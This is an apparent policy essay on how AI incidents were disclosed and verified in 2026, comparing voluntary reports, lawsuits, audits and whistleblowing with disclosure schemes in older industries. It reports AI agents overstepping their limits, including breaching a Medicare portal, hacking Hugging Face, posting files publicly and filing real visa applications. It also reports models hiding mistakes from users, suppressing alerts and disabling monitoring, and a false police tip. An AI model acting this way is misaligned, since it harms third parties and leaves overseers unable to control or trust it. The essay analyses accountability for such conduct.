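In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

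The government went three months without knowing that an AI agent had been inside a health data system, which is a long time. Whether a reporting law would have shortened that delay depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. If the company discovered it only during the wider review of model activity that followed the July attack, a deadline that runs from discovery, as SB 53's does, might not have informed the government much sooner, but better monitoring of the agents could have.

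### OpenAI's disclosure policy

On September 16 OpenAI published the criteria it had promised. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, which it defines broadly as behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

Any employee can flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

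- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** it aims to publish within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** there is no fixed timetable.

The last track is for complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify a third party. The Medicare breach would presumably have belonged there. OpenAI has therefore set itself short deadlines for simple cases but none for many of the cases that outsiders would most want to hear about quickly. The EU code, by contrast, sets shorter deadlines for some of the most serious incidents.

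The first six reports covered events going back almost a year. In October 2025, a model that could not find the information it needed uploaded a file to a hosting service so it could cite the file as a source. In April 2026, agents that were supposed to complete a workbook using only local files had trouble sharing them, so one agent put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link. Other models hid mistakes from users or wrote instructions for future versions of themselves. OpenAI warned that the reports were not a complete list and should not be used to judge how often such incidents happen.

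By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to a count by Fortune. That month it also disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), which an outsider could hardly have discovered.

This is a lot of unwelcome information for a company to volunteer, and it is much more specific than anything in OpenAI's first Hiroshima report. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, as saying that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine. Advocates of mandatory reporting would give the same reason for disclosure. OpenAI also said it wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers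 and regulators, and was working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

For now, OpenAI decides which cases meet its criteria. The company promised the policy after Reuters had exposed the wiki, which suggests that bad publicity did much to produce it. That is a success for the kind of informal accountability Bovens allows for, in which the press asks the questions and embarrassment is the penalty, but it depended on reporters finding the first case.

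### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic announced in July that its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and it disclosed a fourth case on September 9. In October it described several more incidents. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form could not load it, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself had reported the episode to the government.

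In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a stricter duty to report would have shortened the delay only slightly.

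The table compares the dates of seven incidents with the dates on which they became public.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file in order to cite it | October 2025 | September 16, 2026 | 11 months |
| OpenAI agents share files over the public internet | April 2026 | September 16 | 5 months |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring 2026 | Early September | Several months |
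| Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August | October | 5 months from the first |
| OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal | June | September | 3 months |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | October | 3 months |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 16 | 3 days |

The Hugging Face incident came to light sooner than the others because the victim had its own system for detecting intrusions and its own reasons to speak publicly. When disclosure depended on the developer or a reporter, the public waited months. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express, so slow disclosure is not limited to OpenAI and Anthropic.

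### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

After Anthropic's October disclosures, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must report any such incident immediately and promptly repair the damage, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

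The following day, the federal government's National Security Agency, standards institute (NIST) and cybersecurity agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate advanced agents. As Hoefer explains, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company, but not if the agent was following an attacker's hidden instructions, because the attacker is then the main cause.

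This definition fits the events of 2026 much better than SB 53's does. The visa applications appear to meet it, and the German wiki probably does too, because agents set up a channel that OpenAI had not approved. The guidance also covers near-misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. Under the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen controls before they restart a system.

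But the agencies' practices are voluntary, and no federal statute requires the reporting that the task force says developers "must" do. Developers may comply anyway, since the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. Even if they do, the public might learn little, because the planned reports go to federal officials and nothing so far commits them to publishing the reports.

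### Twenty-seven incidents or more than 80

Meanwhile, state officials and members of Congress pressed OpenAI for answers about the July attack. In August, a group of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and accused it of having "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

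California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. The state sued on November 16.

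According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by then but had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has tested these allegations.

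OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour since July, and would continue to share information with Bonta's office. In that statement, he did not dispute either figure or explain the difference between them.

OpenAI had told the public about only a third of its cases if the two figures count the same kind of event, but they may not. One public report can cover many test runs, whereas the private figure may count each run separately. The 80 could include brief escapes that affected nobody, which OpenAI might reasonably consider too minor to publish, and serious cases still under investigation. OpenAI's published list is just as unclear, because it includes cases where models only hid mistakes, which many people would not call a loss of control.

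The state has also sometimes described the larger figure imprecisely. Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The complaint refers only to losses of control, and IBTimes UK stresses that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

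OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing a list of the cases, with the date of each, the systems the agents reached and whether anyone outside the company was affected. It could do so without describing unrepaired security holes. Until such a list is available, the gap of more than 50 cases is good evidence that the public record was incomplete, but it is little help in estimating how much serious misconduct was left out.

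### What each approach can claim

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can fairly credit it with almost everything the public knows in detail about these incidents. Hugging Face published its findings within days, OpenAI described failures inside its own systems, and Anthropic told the government about visa applications that had done no apparent harm. California's main reporting law for frontier developers missed the best-known incident of the year. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the state's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's disclosures.

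Supporters of legal compulsion can point to the count that OpenAI gave to an office investigating it. OpenAI had warned in its public reports that they did not show how common such behaviour was. According to NPR, the count was higher than what OpenAI had disclosed and what outside researchers had found. Legal pressure probably helped to produce the count, though OpenAI may have volunteered it in discussions rather than provided it in response to the subpoena.

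The public learned of the number only because California sued. If OpenAI had filed 80 incident reports under SB 53, the reports would have been confidential. Officials would have learned more in July if the definition of an incident had been broader, but the public would still have depended on OpenAI, Hugging Face and the press.

The power to compel disclosure also had limits. If the complaint is right, OpenAI gave California a total but did not answer its detailed questions, even though the state had subpoena power. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office still did not know the full scope of the problem when it sued.

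### Accountability through a lawsuit

California could bring its case without a reporting law because its first claim relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. The state can ask a court whether those assurances were misleading even if no law required OpenAI to make them.

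The other claim is public nuisance, which in California covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim does not depend on OpenAI's statements, so in principle a state could bring it against a developer that had published nothing.

Together the claims could supply the stages of accountability that voluntary reports lack. In a lawsuit, the state can seek internal documents and question staff under oath, and a judge can penalise a refusal. The court then decides whether the conduct was lawful and can impose consequences. California wants an order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation,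 the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and set a much larger total, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

Pusateri objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their systems. But OpenAI may only be the first defendant, since Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Four advocacy groups have already named more companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before the state's complaint,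 names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies.

Bonta may have another way to enforce OpenAI's commitments. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement binds only OpenAI, and few regulators will ever have a similar chance to bargain with a developer.

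Lawsuits can also discourage the disclosures that make them possible. Hoefer points out that a report of what failed and when engineers knew about it could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next failure. After reading California's complaint, a developer's lawyers could advise the company to publish less. A reporting duty would limit that option, because the company would face a penalty for not reporting.

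Litigation is also slow, and it begins only after someone notices the harm. California had an attack to investigate in July because Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion. If a victim notices nothing and the developer keeps quiet, no attorney general has a reason to issue a subpoena. A reporting duty could bring such incidents to light, but only if the developer detects them and the law's definition covers them.

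## Who checks that company reports are true

California's figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI. The state could demand an answer but had no count of its own to compare with it. A scheme can require companies to report without checking what they say, or check reports that companies make voluntarily. Companies file Hiroshima reports by choice, and nobody audits them. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but no official routinely checks that the developers follow them. Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own policy and has let outsiders review several of them. Listed companies must both publish accounts and hire an auditor.

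There are four main ways to check a developer's claims.

| Kind of check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker can see | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation by invitation | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show | Varies; some evaluators refuse fees | The public, if the company permits, often after redactions |
| Audit by a firm that meets legal standards | Usually the company | Records of whether the company complied | Usually the company | A regulator, with a summary for the public |
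| Government inspection | The government | Whatever the law lets officials demand | Taxpayers | Officials, who decide what to release |
| An employee who speaks up | Nobody | Whatever the job already involves | Nobody, though the employee may lose the job | Whoever the employee tells |

The European Commission can inspect frontier models itself, but it gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Most evidence about how verification works in practice therefore comes from evaluations that companies invited.

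### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited Anthropic with revealing a lot in its August 2026 risk report that it did not have to disclose, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". The nonprofit evaluator METR was able to test that presumption for one section, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves people less time to find and fix problems before the next model arrives.

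*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two.

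METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

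Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, so Anthropic's wording would probably not violate a law against false statements. An outsider with only the public report could not have known how close the figure was to two.

METR released a larger study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It drew on about 15 interviews and about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the current speed-up to AI's help with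 research.

In exchange for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and identify which findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

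The redactions matter because the remaining evidence supports a wide range of conclusions. Much of it comes from an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa explains that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1, which would be barely noticeable, to 2.9, which would be alarming, and that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR presumably relied partly on the redacted evidence to choose between these estimates, and it acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

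### Why Anthropic redacted the evidence

Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, explained further in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off.

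The safety argument for redaction is serious, because a description of how to double the pace of research could help rivals far more than a safety test score would. But Anthropic also has the same commercial reason as any company to keep its methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed to a particular redaction.

McCandlish's argument also applies only to publication, since officials could read the full assessment in confidence without giving rivals a roadmap. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. With the full assessment, a legislature or regulator could judge whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence, which the public cannot do.

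### How much an invited check can achieve

METR published its findings two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had good reason to avoid awkward news. Five days after the reviews appeared, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The reviews may not have caused the announcement, since McCandlish had already promised a report on where the company stood. Still, METR's work gave investors and the public an outside estimate to compare with the company's own, and no American reporting law would have produced one.

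Invited reviewers have also found plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It considered Anthropic's staff survey too small and too poorly framed to support the conclusion, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

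The company being reviewed sets the terms of the review. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to work solely from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Heavy redaction is not routine. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. But if a company can veto publication, published reviews may be more favourable than unpublished ones.

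Anthropic has since given up some of this control. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that it wanted to be "publicly accountable" but could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would give evaluators deep access and have them share their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

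- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. They may challenge the redactions in public.
- METR is in the third, with similar publication rights. Six of its staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

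Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The new terms are better than a veto, but Anthropic can still remove information it considers commercially sensitive, so the terms would not have prevented the dispute over METR's acceleration study, which began earlier and separately.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges thinks that accountants'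 conflict-of-interest rules would probably disqualify METR.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs shares the complaint about staffing. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and contrasted them with the teams of examiners that supervisors station in large banks. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement as a rare step that other developers should copy.

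METR's November findings partly rebut the charge that it is too close to Anthropic, because an evaluator under Anthropic's influence would be unlikely to say publicly that the company's report was misleadingly low. But METR still lacks the authority to make Anthropic allow it on site next year, or to review a developer that never invites it.

### Illinois requires audits

A law can remove that choice. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Its main duties apply at the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the audits begin on January 1, 2028, and cover whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. The state's emergency agency and attorney general will receive the full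 report, and the public will get a redacted summary.

This arrangement avoids the worst problem with METR's study because officials can see evidence that rivals cannot. It could also settle disputes, such as whether OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control as its framework describes, because an auditor could ask for the assessment. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* says that auditors must have suitable expertise and no financial conflicts of interest. Developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

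The developer hires the auditor, who therefore has some reason to keep the developer happy. A bigger weakness is the standard the auditor applies. If that standard is the developer's own framework, the auditor can find that the developer skipped a promised test, but cannot fail it for promising too little.

A representative of TechNet, an industry group, raised a related objection in committee, warning that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting companies could do the work. Even with enough auditors, the lack of a standard means that two competent ones could reasonably disagree about whether a company's testing was "appropriate".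 OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the House passed it 110–0.

### California regulates the auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, and the sponsor of AB 1405, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that the industry could not simply "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The laws regulate who may act as an auditor (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*), but neither requires a developer to hire one.

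From January 1, 2029, anyone who audits whether an AI company has the controls that state law requires must first register with a state agency. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

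Auditors can also seek to become Independent Verification Organizations, a higher, voluntary status that carries a government credential. Developers have some incentive to hire one, because an audit can help reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm. On September 18 Newsom signed an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing these organisations inside frontier companies.

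California's independence rules are more detailed than anything that governs METR's work, but they may not apply to reviews like November's. They cover audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law, and no state law limits how fast a company may accelerate its research. The two states' timetables also do not match, because Illinois will require audits a year before California requires auditors to register, unless the executive order moves the date.

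The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits nationwide, but Congress has not yet passed it. For now, the closest thing to a national rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. They can withdraw this pledge as easily as any other.

### Employees who speak up

Auditors and evaluators have to know what to ask for. A company's employees may already know that a team skipped a test or that managers softened a conclusion, so they can reveal problems that an outsider would not think to look for.

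SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

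These protections cover only a "covered employee", which the law defines as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the training cluster and happens to see a model tampering with its logs probably does not. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, including the engineer, who reports a suspected crime or other violation to the authorities. The gap in protection is therefore widest for dangers that break no law, and there may be many of these because so few laws cover AI. SB 53's list of recipients for protected reports also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators.

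That omission became relevant in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

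The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, which had investigated OpenAI's July break-in, was part of the job. Korbak also reported being told that the problem was how this communication was handled. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

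Both accounts could be partly true. A company that cooperates with an evaluator still needs rules about confidential information, and someone whose job is to brief the evaluator can break those rules. But if the line between cooperation and misconduct is unclear, cautious employees will say less, whatever OpenAI intended. SB 53 might not have helped the three even if their conversations with METR had concerned a catastrophic risk, because METR is neither a public authority nor a colleague.

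The dispute affects invited evaluations beyond OpenAI, since METR's study of Anthropic relied on staff who were willing to explain the numbers. On October 14, five days after OpenAI announced the dismissals, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview employees in private.

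## What voluntary and mandatory disclosure achieved in other industries

Several older industries have run disclosure schemes long enough for researchers to measure some of the effects. Both sides of the AI debate can find support in the results. A voluntary programme in the chemical industry did not measurably reduce pollution but may have prevented accidents. The most impressive result from the most admired mandatory scheme, which covers restaurants, probably does not hold up.

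### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's worst event of the decade was the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Polls suggested the public blamed the whole industry, so even a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. In 1989 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

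King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a programme that listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the form. No outsider had to check the assessment, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Hiroshima framework has much the same design, though it does publish each company's answers.

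King and Lenox tested Responsible Care using the toxic emissions that about 3,600 chemical plants had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than comparable companies that did not. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. A stricter model did not confirm the slower improvement, so King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme had done harm.

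They suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen". If every member carries the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell clean companies from dirty ones, and the dirty ones have more to gain from the badge. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, possibly because critics had turned their attention to them.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data up to 2001. They found that plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to statistically equivalent plants.

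The same two economists also produced the best evidence in the programme's favour. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimate that taking part cut the likelihood of accidents by 69.3%, or about three accidents per 100 plants a year. A different method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year. Both estimates favour Responsible Care, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

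One plausible reason for the contrast is that an explosion costs the company money and makes the news, while a slow leak of solvent does neither. Companies also had reason to care about each other's accidents. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident damaged other chemical firms, but less so after the industry set up its self-regulatory body.

The industry answered its critics by changing the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and a security programme that third parties would verify. From 2005 members had to obtain outside certification, the reform King and Lenox had hoped for. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996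 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. Checking that a company has a management system may not change how much it emits.

Self-regulation seems to have worked better among American nuclear power companies. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, regulation limited competition among them, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a company that ignored the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

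### The Toxics Release Inventory

King and Lenox could evaluate a voluntary programme only because a law had already made companies report their pollution. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, partly in response to the Bhopal disaster. Since 1987, manufacturing plants with ten or more full-time staff have had to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, if they handle more than a set amount of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant. King and Lenox say that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

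Supporters of mandatory reporting often point out that the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions then fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. But almost every sizeable plant had to report, so there is no obvious group of non-reporting plants to compare them with, and other environmental rules were tightening over the same period. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle. The inventory probably increased that pressure, though nobody can say by how much.

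Companies also produce the figures themselves, and a plant may estimate its releases instead of measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared reported falls in air emissions with readings from EPA monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*. For some chemicals, the air had not improved as much as the reports implied. Reported emissions can fall without any real reduction if a plant changes its estimation method or lies.

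Simple totals can mislead even when every figure is accurate. King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, counting one pound of a highly toxic substance such as arsenic as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. If a plant cut its alcohol releases by 4,000 pounds and added one pound of arsenic, its total would fall by 3,999 pounds, but its weighted emissions would rise.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

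Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades to display in their windows in January 1998. Government inspectors award the grades after unannounced visits, so restaurants cannot choose what to disclose. Some cities in the county required restaurants to post their grades from the start, while others at first let them decide.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that after restaurants began posting hygiene grades, inspection scores rose by about 5%, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. The estimated fall in admissions was nearly the same whether posting was voluntary or compulsory. This looked like unravelling, with inspectors providing the proof that the theory requires.

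The finding became famous, and nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the public debates it identified about whether to adopt grading.

Ho and colleagues came to question the result while designing a trial of grading in Seattle. They calculated that hospital admissions fluctuate so much that they would struggle to detect even a 20% effect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the original five years of hospital data to 26. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, and admissions then fell across the region as the outbreak subsided. When they applied the original method to southern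 counties that had not changed their grading policies, they found the same "effect".

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of California, but accepted that the difference was insignificant when they compared the county only with the rest of southern California. The critics responded in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two earlier years of data removes the evidence of any effect. The critics' argument is stronger, because the nearby counties went through the same outbreak and are the fairer comparison.

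The other two findings still stand, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A grade rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003. More lenient inspectors could account for some of that rise, but other evidence suggests that customers pay attention when the information reaches them at the right moment. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received an alert became less likely to receive another.

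Restaurants had some reason to stay clean even before hygiene grade cards. In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) found that belonging to a chain encouraged good hygiene, although franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Grade cards still improved hygiene significantly, so they concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

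### Near-miss reports in aviation

On December 1, 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill this gap.

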